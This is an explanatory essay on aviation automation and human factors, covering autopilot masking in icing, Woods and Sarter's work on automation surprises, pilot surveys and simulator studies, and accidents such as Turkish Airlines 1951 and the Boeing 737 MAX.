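Masking by autopilots in ice was already a known hazard. On October 31, 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 had crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, an accident covered in the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996). The NTSB urgently recommended that the FAA stop pilots from using the autopilot in ice on that type of aircraft, because it could hide changes in how the aircraft was flying. The FAA did so, but allowed exceptions for aircraft with certain modifications and for airlines with alternative procedures and training. In 1996 Comair's manuals banned the autopilot in icing from unusually large droplets because of masking, but the ban was of little use to a crew that did not realise ice was forming.

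After the Comair accident, the NTSB recommended that pilots of turboprop airliners disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they switch on the anti-ice systems. Critics of over-automation would choose this remedy. The manufacturer had suggested a milder measure, using a setting that halves the bank angle the autopilot can command. The NTSB doubted this would be enough, because the autopilot returned to normal bank angles whenever its lateral mode changed, and a crew busy with an approach might forget to reselect the setting.

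It also recommended an audible warning in all airliners with autopilots when the bank or pitch exceeds the maximum the autopilot can command. The Comair aircraft had no warning between about 25 degrees of bank and 45 degrees, where the autopilot disconnected automatically. A separate system called out "bank angle", but only above 50 degrees. Its manufacturer had originally set the threshold at 40 degrees, but raised it because the FAA expected too many nuisance warnings during training flights. The manufacturer told investigators that it would be fairly simple to use a lower threshold, such as 30 or 35 degrees, whenever the autopilot was on.

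In the terms of the model, this warning monitors x and not u. It sounds only once the autopilot is failing to hold the aircraft where it should be, and it does not show how much authority is left. On the Comair flight, the bank passed 30 degrees only about eight seconds before the upset. That might have been enough time for the pilots to take the controls and lower the nose, and the NTSB thought a warning might have let them avoid the upset. On China Airlines 006, by contrast, a warning at 30 degrees would have come after the autopilot had been at its limit for most of a minute.

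### What the model leaves out

The warning in the model lasts 20 minutes because the disturbance grows slowly. If d grew by 2 percentage points a second, a pilot who saw u at 60 percent would have 20 seconds. If a fault immediately exceeded the autopilot's authority, a gauge for u would give no warning. China Airlines 006 lies between these cases, since the wheel moved from 7 degrees to about 20 within about half a minute of the flameout.

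The model also assumes steady flight, in which any lasting correction is a sign of trouble. During a turn or in turbulence, u changes for ordinary reasons. The Comair pilots were making descents, turns and speed changes, and the NTSB thought this, together with the autopilot, might have kept them from noticing the gradual loss of performance. A gauge for the autopilot's roll correction would have shown a clear conflict only in the last 15 seconds or so, when the wheel was turning right in a left-hand turn. The ice's earlier effects were more likely to appear as, for example, lower speed or a need for more engine power. This autopilot did not control the engines, so no single measure of its effort would have shown the whole problem.

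Sometimes the correction adds to the fault. On an iced wing, lowering an aileron to raise that wing can make the airflow separate and reduce the lift. The NTSB listed this among the possible factors in the Comair accident, and noted that it could weaken or even reverse the effect of turning the control wheel. The relation x = d/K would then no longer hold.

A sensor fault can go unnoticed on both gauges. Suppose the bank sensor slowly drifts until it reads 5 degrees too far to the right. The autopilot will bank the aircraft 5 degrees to the left to bring the reading back to zero. With no outside disturbance to oppose, u settles near zero too. If the pilot's display uses the same sensor, both x and u look normal, and only an independent instrument or the view outside will reveal the bank.

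## What makes automation strong, silent and difficult to direct?

In the fuel leak and the icing accidents, the autopilot was compensating for a problem outside itself. As computers took over more of the flying in the 1980s, pilots also had trouble telling why the automation itself had changed the aircraft's speed, path or mode. Earl Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, points out that both of Norman's autopilot cases come from traditional jets, and that newer aircraft have problems of their own.

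Woods and Sarter started with those newer aircraft. They surveyed pilots, watched crews in training and ran simulator studies, and in their 1998 report they described aspects of cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". A book chapter with the same title followed in 2000, and later writing shortened the phrase to "strong, silent, difficult to direct". By 2024 Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker were warning of automation that is "wrong, strong, and silent". The shorter versions lose two qualifications. The original phrase applies only to some functions of cockpit automation, and only at some moments, mainly when a crew is in a hurry.

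### The three adjectives

"Strong" refers to authority, which is what a machine is permitted and able to do without a new instruction. "Silent" means that people have to do a lot of mental work to find out what the machine is doing and will do next, even if the data are on a display somewhere. "Difficult to direct" means that they can't easily change what it does without taking over completely.

An accident at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994 involved automation that was strong, silent and difficult to direct. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. The automation began to raise the nose with the pitch trim, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose higher or lower. The pilots, still trying to land, pushed the nose down with the elevator,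 the part of the tail that the control column moves. They could not work out that the trim was opposing them, and on that version of the aircraft they could not override the autopilot by pushing on the column. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

If the trim had been too weak to overpower the elevator, the pilots could have kept the nose down and continued the landing, though puzzled by the heavy controls. If a display had clearly shown that the autopilot was trimming for a climb, they might have switched the mode off. And if a firm push on the column had disconnected the autopilot, they could have stopped the trim from moving any further, even without understanding why it had moved. We can't confirm these outcomes, and an approach to landing leaves little time to respond. But removing any one of the three properties would have made the other two much less harmful.

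The same reasoning applies to Norman's fuel leak example. The autopilot was strong and silent, but the crew had time, and they regained control by disconnecting it. On China Airlines 006 the captain could disconnect the autopilot just as easily, but doing so removed its whole correction at once. A crew that can only leave a machine alone or take over everything has little ability to direct it, even if the disconnect switch works well.

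### When automation surprises people

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The misunderstanding starts earlier, when the crew's idea of the automation's settings stops matching the real ones. The crew may not notice until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, which can leave too little time to recover.

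In their view, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their mental models of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 shows how this can happen. In the aircraft's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle and the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Sarter and Woods list three ways to activate this mode. A pilot could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in "expedite" mode, or select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The third happened at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realize how close he was to the old target, so he did not expect the mode to change and had no reason to check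 whether it had. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The pilot had given an instruction, but he had not asked for open descent. The first condition is therefore slightly ambiguous, since almost every mode change follows from something somebody did earlier. The important question is whether the person would recognize the change as a result of their own action.

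The conditions also don't match the three adjectives exactly. Acting without a fresh instruction requires some authority, and weak feedback is what "silent" means, but gaps in a mental model concern people and their training. The conditions don't include difficulty of direction because it affects how well a crew recovers from a surprise more than whether they have one. Many surprises need little recovery. Decision Research's project description, *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, treats surprises that don't threaten the flight as a nuisance that adds to the workload.

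### Earl Wiener's questions

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. Woods and Sarter extended a list of questions from this report to show what pilots ask when automation confuses them. At Bangalore, an observable system would have made the following answers easy to find.

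| Pilot's question | Answer at Bangalore |
|---|---|
| What is it doing now? | Descending with the engines at idle |
| Why is it doing this? | Without engine power, it can hold the selected speed only by descending steeply |
| How did I get into this mode? | You selected a lower altitude within 200 feet of the old target |
| What will it do next? | Keep descending, ignoring the altitude limits in the programmed route |

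A pilot who looks at the label "open descent" and remembers what the mode does can answer the first question, but has to work out the answers to the others from memory.

Some items on the list are about more than information. "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" is a question about directing the machine, and "Stop interrupting me while I am busy" is a complaint about timing, so better displays alone would not satisfy either pilot.

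### Data that are present but hard to use

Observability is high when it takes little mental work to extract meaning from the available data. Data availability, by contrast, only requires the data to be somewhere in the cockpit. The term "observability" names what Norman had noticed about the turned control wheel.

A pilot's report reprinted by Wiener shows the difference. An airliner was approaching Atlanta on autopilot, following a radio beam that lines up with the runway. The captain turned a knob to set the heading for an abandoned landing, and without noticing pushed it in far enough to engage "heading hold". The autopilot stopped following the beam, and the aircraft drifted right. The mode label changed correctly, but neither pilot saw it. The steering guidance on the main display stayed centred because it was now based on the held heading instead of the beam. The drift was too small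 to see on the map, which was set to a 20-mile scale. The first officer realized what had happened only when another instrument showed that they should already be descending. He disconnected the autopilot and turned back, and then the controller called to say they were drifting towards the parallel approach path.

Every display in that cockpit was accurate. Woods and Sarter call mode labels crude and quote a pilot who told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". They expect little from reminders to look more carefully or small improvements to the labels.

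One proposed test of observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. Wiener saw this happen on a Boeing 767 about to leave Atlanta for Miami. The route included a navigation point near Tampa named TEPEE, but the captain typed TEEPE, which is near Waco, Texas, and the computer accepted it. The map then showed the route turning sharply west-southwest instead of running south, and the crew saw the mistake immediately, although nobody had been checking the spelling. Some Boeing 737s had the same flight computer but no map, so their crews would have had to catch the error another way.

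The two cases involve the same kind of map, so observability can't depend on the display alone. A wrong turn of several hundred miles is obvious on a map, but a small drift doesn't show at a 20-mile scale. A display that is very easy to read can also make a false picture more convincing. Wiener describes "map shifts", in which the computer's estimate of the aircraft's position is slightly off and the map is displaced to match. Pilots found the map so helpful that they could become less critical of it, and he thought they would be better off if it disappeared entirely during a map shift.

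### How small problems become large ones

According to Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, people have to handle more information as a process runs into more trouble or events speed up. They have more to monitor and communicate, and more demands on their attention. If operating a computer also takes effort, much of that effort tends to come at the same moments. Earl Wiener called such equipment "clumsy automation". *Automation Problems*, a lecture slide from the University of California, San Diego, defines it as automation that helps where people don't need help and fails to help where they do.

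Another report in Wiener's collection is a mild example. Air traffic control told a crew to cross a certain point at 27,000 feet. The captain wanted to make the computer start the descent earlier by falsely entering that they would use the anti-ice system, while the first officer wanted to enter a crossing point five miles short of the real one. Their training had encouraged them to use the automation as fully as possible. While they debated and typed, the aircraft flew level and they used up the time they needed for the descent. They then went down at 6,000 feet a minute with simpler autopilot settings and crossed the point 250 to 500 feet too high.

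No harm followed, but the sequence began like what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident. In these accidents, an apparently minor event creates a recoverable situation. The people and the automation together then make it serious through a series of misjudgements, omissions and miscommunications. Woods and colleagues first described the pattern in anesthesia incidents. Aviation investigators use the term "controlled flight into terrain" when a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Woods and Sarter suggest that "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of these accidents better, because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

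They give two reasons why such accidents are rare. Several unfavourable circumstances usually have to coincide, such as fatigue, an unusual flight and weak teamwork. Skilled people also work around the automation's weaknesses, for example by avoiding certain features. They heard from training managers that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". This expertise protects passengers, but it also makes the design look better than it is.

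### The literal-minded machine

The word "wrong" in the 2024 phrase refers to an older idea. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, traces it to a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (not Earl Wiener, the aviation researcher), who founded the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In Woods's summary, artificial agents are literal-minded, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. A literal-minded machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the real one, so it can take the right action for the modelled situation when the real situation is different. An article on SKYbrary draws a similar lesson from Norbert Wiener's later *God and Golem, Inc.*, in which the computer, like the golem of Jewish legend, does what its program specifies, which is not necessarily what its users want.

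The computer that accepted TEEPE was literal-minded in this sense. TEEPE was a valid name, so the computer added it to the route from Georgia to Florida, although TEEPE is in Texas. Earl Wiener calls such machines "dumb and dutiful". He thought that if nobody had noticed the error, the computer would probably have warned that there was not enough fuel, and so caught the error for the wrong reason. Automation can also act on false sensor readings, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

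Literal-mindedness makes silence more dangerous. A literal-minded machine can't detect when its model of the situation is wrong, so it can't respond by handing over control or asking for help. Someone else has to compare its model with the real situation, and they can do that only if they can see the model.

### Where Woods departs from Norman

Woods and Sarter agree with Norman that neither human error nor over-automation explains these events. They cite his paper to support their own explanation, that people and machines failed to coordinate. Norman had also asked designers to examine the whole system, including the crew, but he attributed the fault to the machine, which was too limited to keep people informed. Woods and Sarter instead attribute it to how people and machines work together, and their standard example is the mode error, which requires both a pilot and a device.

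This leads them to reject a conclusion many readers might draw, that the designers are to blame. They argue that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" makes no progress, because it still means looking for one faulty part. Both of the old explanations were still in use when they wrote. They quote a 1997 Airbus presentation that blamed "clear misuse of automation" for the crashes of "trouble free aircraft" and complained about human factors specialists who opposed automation as such. Designers also told them that a system had "performed as designed", which can be true of a machine that follows its instructions literally in almost any accident.

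The practical disagreement is about how intelligent a machine must be to discuss its own difficulties. Norman thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do so, and that a perfect one would not need to. Wiener imagined an autopilot announcing that it was steadily adding aileron and that something must be making the thrust uneven. He thought existing equipment could do this without much difficulty for a known fault. Like Norman, he saw that the hard part was covering the vast number of conditions that designers might not foresee.

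Woods and Sarter argue that as machines gain autonomy and authority, their observability has to increase too, or surprises will follow. The masking model supports this, because an autopilot with twice the authority can leave the pilot with a disturbance twice as large. But a designer can't use their rule to calculate how much observability a given amount of authority requires. The rule also matters much less for a function that people never need to supervise or take back. Woods would answer that people will still need to supervise literal-minded machines or take back control from them, because the world keeps producing new situations.

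### Is "coordination breakdown" an explanation?

Any accident that involves a person and a computer can look like a coordination breakdown afterwards. If the only evidence of poor coordination is that the crew misunderstood the automation, the term "coordination breakdown" restates the misunderstanding rather than explaining it.

An accident meets Woods and Sarter's test for going sour if reviewers, with hindsight, say that all the necessary data were available and wonder why nobody put them together. The test is weak because reviewers could say that about many accidents, including some with no automation, such as the one on Cape Cod. It identifies accidents that look obvious in retrospect but does not show what caused them.

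The three conditions are more useful because they can be tested. If they are right, surprises should cluster around indirect mode changes and unfamiliar situations, and should be less common when a pilot directly commands a change that the displays show clearly. The claim that crews detect trouble from the aircraft's behaviour would be wrong if crews in a simulator usually caught it from the mode labels. Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight around events of this kind, which they chose in advance to probe what pilots knew about the automation. Woods and Sarter also report that the same breakdowns occur on ordinary flights, mostly without serious consequences. These flights provide better evidence than accidents alone because nobody selected them for bad outcomes.

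The causes are hard to separate. Sarter and Woods name two, faulty mental models and opaque indications, which point to different remedies. If training alone removed most surprises, silence would be a smaller part of the problem than the phrase "strong, silent and difficult to direct" suggests. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since a pilot who can't see why a mode changed can't learn the rule from the experience.

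Earl Wiener reports a simulator study that compared crews in a DC-9, which has a traditional cockpit, with crews in an MD-88, a related aircraft with an advanced one. Two independent analyses found no statistically significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors. The study therefore did not support what Wiener and his colleague Renwick Curry had suggested, that automation removes small errors but may make the remaining ones more severe. The result does not contradict Woods and Sarter, who make a narrower claim about when surprises occur. To test their claim about feedback, researchers would have to give similar crews the same automation and the same planted events, and change only the displays.

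## How often do pilots lose track of what their automation is doing?

*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch pilots, found that airline pilots each experience about three automation surprises a year. In an earlier simulator study, 16 of 20 pilots described a way of abandoning a takeoff that would have left the automation working against them. These results are compatible because a survey counts only the surprises that pilots notice and remember, while a simulator can also expose misunderstandings that might not matter for years.

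### What pilots reported

In 1986 and 1987, Wiener asked volunteer Boeing 757 pilots how far they agreed with statements about the aircraft. By Sarter and Woods's reading of his charts, about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20 percent agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. These percentages don't measure how often surprises occurred, since a pilot mildly surprised once a year and one surprised every week could both agree. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* notes that attitude surveys also assume a close relationship between attitudes and behaviour.

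To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, including 72 percent of those who had never flown a computerised cockpit before and 42 percent of those who had. About 45 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. That is more than twice Wiener's figure, perhaps because many of the 737 pilots were newer to their aircraft.

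Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the other 752. About 90 pilots said the automation still surprised them. The share for the whole group would be 10 percent if none of the 752 would have agreed, and 95 percent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but pilots who had a surprise to report had more reason to reply, which probably raised the share of respondents who reported surprises.

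The low response rate matters less for the incidents the pilots described, because a single accurate account shows that a kind of surprise can happen. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, the function that plans and flies climbs and descents. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the pilots did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the planned start of the descent, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. They then started the descent, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which caused an air traffic control alert.

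Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In smaller groups of reports, pilots lost track of which target the automation was following, or changed the speed on one page of the computer and found that another page still held the old value. But 54 reports were about data entry, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software and each accepted a different format. Pilots know something is wrong when the computer rejects an entry, so these reports describe a frustrating interface more than a loss of awareness.

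### The simulator study

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during fifteen training sessions. The crews soon mastered routine operations, but even late in the course many could follow a procedure without being able to explain why it worked. Their difficulties resembled those in the survey, and Sarter and Woods used both sets of findings to design a test.

In the test, 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures, recorded what the pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments. Few of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or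 setting up a holding pattern.

Just before takeoff, the pilots had to describe how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. On this aircraft, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to takeoff power, and the pilot can position them by hand only from 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again, adding thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

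Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect it, three realised they had left this out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. The other four gave the correct procedure at once, but one of them thought it was standard practice and did not know what it prevented.

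None of the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, so their answers don't show what they would have done on a runway. A pilot with a hand on the levers would probably feel them move, and might hold them back or disconnect the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would do this in time, because someone who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to guard against it.

Other parts of the test also caused trouble:

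| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available during a landing | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Switch on a mode after entering a new target | 7 of 20 forgot at least once |
| Select a lower altitude before using the approach mode to descend | 8 of 20 did not, and the aircraft stayed level |

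The last two rows record what pilots did rather than what they reported. Five of the six trainees forgot to switch on a mode at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped less with the approach mode, where five of the 14 made the mistake and were surprised that the aircraft did not start descending.

Some pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots overestimate how well they understand the system because they can rely on a few familiar methods and seldom meet a situation that exposes a gap. If so, surveys tend to understate the problem, since pilots can't report gaps they haven't discovered.

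### Missing knowledge and missing feedback

The question about the aborted takeoff tested the pilots' knowledge, because nothing had happened yet for a display to show. Of the 16 who left the autothrottle out of their answers, 13 did not understand how it behaves during takeoff. The other three could explain it but had not used what they knew. More facts about the system would help the 13, but the other three needed practice in applying their knowledge.

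A failure later in the flight tested feedback more directly. During the final approach, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope pointer and steering bars disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the main display. The researchers did not time them exactly, but an aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute reaches the ground from 3,000 feet in just over four minutes. Understanding the system would not have helped a pilot who had not noticed the missing pointer. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault.

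Sarter and Woods tested knowledge and feedback in the same flight. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested knowledge alone. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of automation surprises and asked what had caused them. They split five cases between two versions of the questionnaire and could analyse 178 of the replies.

In the easiest case, an aircraft approached the beam that lines it up with the runway at too sharp an angle and overshot, and 83 percent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest case, the aircraft missed the altitude limits on a descent that the pilot had programmed correctly, and the share fell to 21 percent. Mauro and colleagues think the first case was easier because a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem. The second case depended on calculations that the computer does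 not show.

Pilots with more flying hours or a higher rank did not explain the cases significantly better. Captains rated the flight management system as easier to understand than first officers did but explained it no better, which fits Sarter and Woods's suspicion about overconfidence. However, some wrong answers may have been about unfamiliar equipment, because the researchers asked pilots to explain every case on their form whether or not it applied to the aircraft type they flew.

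One of the five cases involved the same phase of flight as the indirect mode change at Bangalore in 1990. As an aircraft nears its target altitude, the automation enters a short phase in which it prepares to level off. Selecting a new altitude during this phase can have a different effect than selecting it a few seconds earlier. In the questionnaire, the aircraft did not respond to the new altitude and kept climbing. About half of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations, and 42 percent gave none.

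The pilot at Bangalore could have predicted the change to open descent only if he knew the rule and how close the aircraft still was to its old target. He could have noticed the change afterwards only by seeing the new mode label or recognising what the engines were doing. Training could have taught him the rule, but he could learn the rest only from the cockpit at that moment. Nobody knows which of these he lacked, and any one of them might have prevented the accident.

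### The more independent A320

The Airbus A320 gave its automation more authority and autonomy than the 737-300 and the 757, which belonged to the first generation of computerised airliners. To find out whether A320 pilots had the same difficulties, Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, asked them how they monitored the automation and collected their accounts of times it had surprised them.

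Sarter and Woods (2000) followed this with a full-mission simulation, published under the same main title. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the system was more autonomous and its parts affected one another more.

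### Do pilots look at the mode labels?

On some Boeing displays, a green box appears briefly around a mode label when the mode changes. Boeing's research indicated that pilots still miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Missing the box does little harm if the pilot already expected the change. It matters most when the change is unexpected, which is also when the pilot has the least reason to look at the label.

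Eye-tracking can help distinguish pilots who don't look at a label from those who look but don't understand it. Randall Mumaw of Boeing worked on such a study with Sarter and Wickens, both then at the University of Illinois, and with NASA. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers planted problems, including false mode labels, recorded where the pilots looked, and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards.

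In one of these problems, the aircraft was cruising in a version of vertical navigation that would not start the descent, and the mode label showed this. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label but done nothing, and seven apparently never looked at it. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had stayed level.

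A brighter label might have helped the seven, but probably not the nine, who needed to know what the label meant for the descent. They could have learned this in training, or from a message that the aircraft was not going to descend. The study therefore supports Woods and Sarter's distinction between having data on a display and being able to use it easily, but it doesn't show which remedy would work better.

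The eye-tracking data also showed that pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. That priority is sensible, since pilots use the basic information to judge whether the aircraft is safe now. It also helps explain why crews so often discover a mode problem from what the aircraft does.

Eye-tracking can't show everything a pilot notices. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots may look at a display while thinking about something else, and that they can notice movement in their peripheral vision. False labels are also a demanding test, because a pilot who sees one has to decide that the display itself is wrong.

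In both this study and the 737 test, a researcher or instructor took the second pilot's role. In normal service, a second pilot might catch some of what the first one misses. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) reports that most research on monitoring has looked at individuals flying the aircraft, and very little at whole crews.

### Surprises on ordinary flights

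De Boer and Hurts studied automation surprises outside the simulator. They recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and briefings before flights. A questionnaire asked the pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The average of three surprises a year comes from their replies. The pilots typically made about 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

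Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. The researchers estimated that about once every one to three years, a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex flight control modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, a second analysis of the same survey, De Boer and Dekker (2017) report that only one of the 180 surprises the pilots described led to aircraft damage.

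Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* cites a similar figure from researcher Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, who averaged two mode confusions a year. Vertical navigation was the main source, as it had been on the 737-300. The slightly lower number makes sense because mode confusion is a narrower category than automation surprise.

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch replies to examine whether pilots are surprised because they trust the automation too much and stop paying attention, or because they struggle to make sense of a complex system. They favoured the second explanation, partly because 59 percent of pilots trusted the automation as much after the surprise as before. Also, 89 percent said they had noticed the problem themselves, and only 5 percent said a colleague had pointed it out.

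The last result looks too flattering to the respondents. If one member of a two-pilot crew usually noticed first, respondents should have credited their colleagues about as often as themselves. Perhaps both pilots tended to notice at the same time when the aircraft did something odd, or people remember their own discoveries better. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that respondents' wish to protect their self-esteem could have affected their answers.

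The pilots' explanations are also hard to interpret. In 63 percent of cases, pilots named a system malfunction as one of the causes. De Boer and Dekker took this as evidence that the pilots misunderstood a system that was working properly, because aircraft equipment is so reliable. That may often be true, but they did not check the individual cases. They also played down excessive trust, reporting it as 12 percent of the 315 causes that pilots named. Pilots named it in 21 percent of the 180 surprises, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 63 percent for malfunctions.

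### Turning test results into frequencies

Woods and Sarter compare the evidence to a funnel. Coordination problems are easy to find in simulators, occasional and mostly harmless on ordinary flights, and only rarely part of an accident. One reason is that the researchers chose difficult situations on purpose. The number of misjudgements per flight depends on how often a situation arises as well as on how many pilots would misjudge it:

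misjudgements per flight = (situations per flight) × (chance of misjudging each one)

A simulator study measures only how often pilots make a mistake once the situation arises. Suppose, for illustration, that crews abandon one takeoff in 20,000 below 64 knots with the autothrottle on. If 80 percent of pilots would then leave the autothrottle engaged, the mistake would happen once in 25,000 takeoffs. For a pilot who flies 28 flights a month, that is about once in 75 years. An error that four pilots in five would make could therefore be almost absent from airline records. Averaging several simulator studies would not give a rate for ordinary flights.

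Field surveys count only the surprises that pilots noticed, recognised as surprises and remembered. A pilot can have the wrong mode in mind for an hour and never find out if the aircraft happens to do what the pilot expected. This would make three a year too low as an estimate of how often pilots lose track. But pilots who had recently had a surprise may have been more willing to answer, which would make it too high. De Boer and Dekker accept that voluntary participation may have biased their estimate.

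An airline with 1,000 pilots like those in the Dutch survey could expect about 3,000 reports of surprise a year, and up to 300 of them would involve an undesired aircraft state. If both pilots in a crew usually reported the same event, the number of separate events would be lower, perhaps by half.

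## Do later accidents and software outages fit the diagnosis?

Accidents are too rare to show how often crews lose track of what their automation is doing, but investigations of them give more detail than any survey can. Norman, Woods and Sarter had all published their main arguments before 2009, so the crashes of 2009, 2018 and 2019 are a fair test of those arguments. Missing feedback can explain a crash only if the equipment held information that the crew lacked while they still had the time and means to use it.

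### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The autothrottle therefore cut the thrust as it would just before touchdown. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people and injuring 120.

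A timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows that the throttles went to idle at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it kept following the glideslope. With the engines at idle, it could do this only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft. As in the masking accidents, the quantity the autopilot controlled looked normal while the safety margin shrank. The crew noticed neither the falling speed nor the rising nose until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

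The cockpit displayed the autothrottle's mode, but ambiguously. In a human factors report on the accident, Dekker (2023) points out that no autothrottle indication in that cockpit was unique to the landing mode, "retard flare". The approach made the ambiguity worse because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. The crew had to descend steeply to reach the glideslope, and pilots doing that expect the engines to be at idle.

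The crew knew something was wrong with the left altimeter because they had seen problems with it earlier in the descent. But there was no failure flag or warning in the cockpit, and knowing about the problem would have helped only if they also realized that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter. They were also busy with the autopilots, having tried to engage the second one, as their airline trained them to do, only for the first to disconnect instead.

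A message at 2,000 feet that the autothrottle had started its landing sequence would probably have helped. Even descending at a fairly steep 1,000 feet a minute, the crew would have had a minute before they reached 1,000 feet, where they should have abandoned the approach anyway because it was not stable. They continued, and the airspeed indicator was showing the loss of speed. Both are reasons not to blame the accident entirely on the display. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Dutch Safety Board blamed a combination of circumstances, including the crew's failure to follow procedures.

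As another remedy, a computer could have compared the readings from the aircraft's two altimeters and rejected the height of −8 feet without involving the crew.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and Lion Air flight 610

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes centrally involve the same choice between informing the crew and checking the sensors. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that these would probably affect how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, explains that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no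 simulator training.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was high. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this also reset the system, which could activate again five seconds later. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

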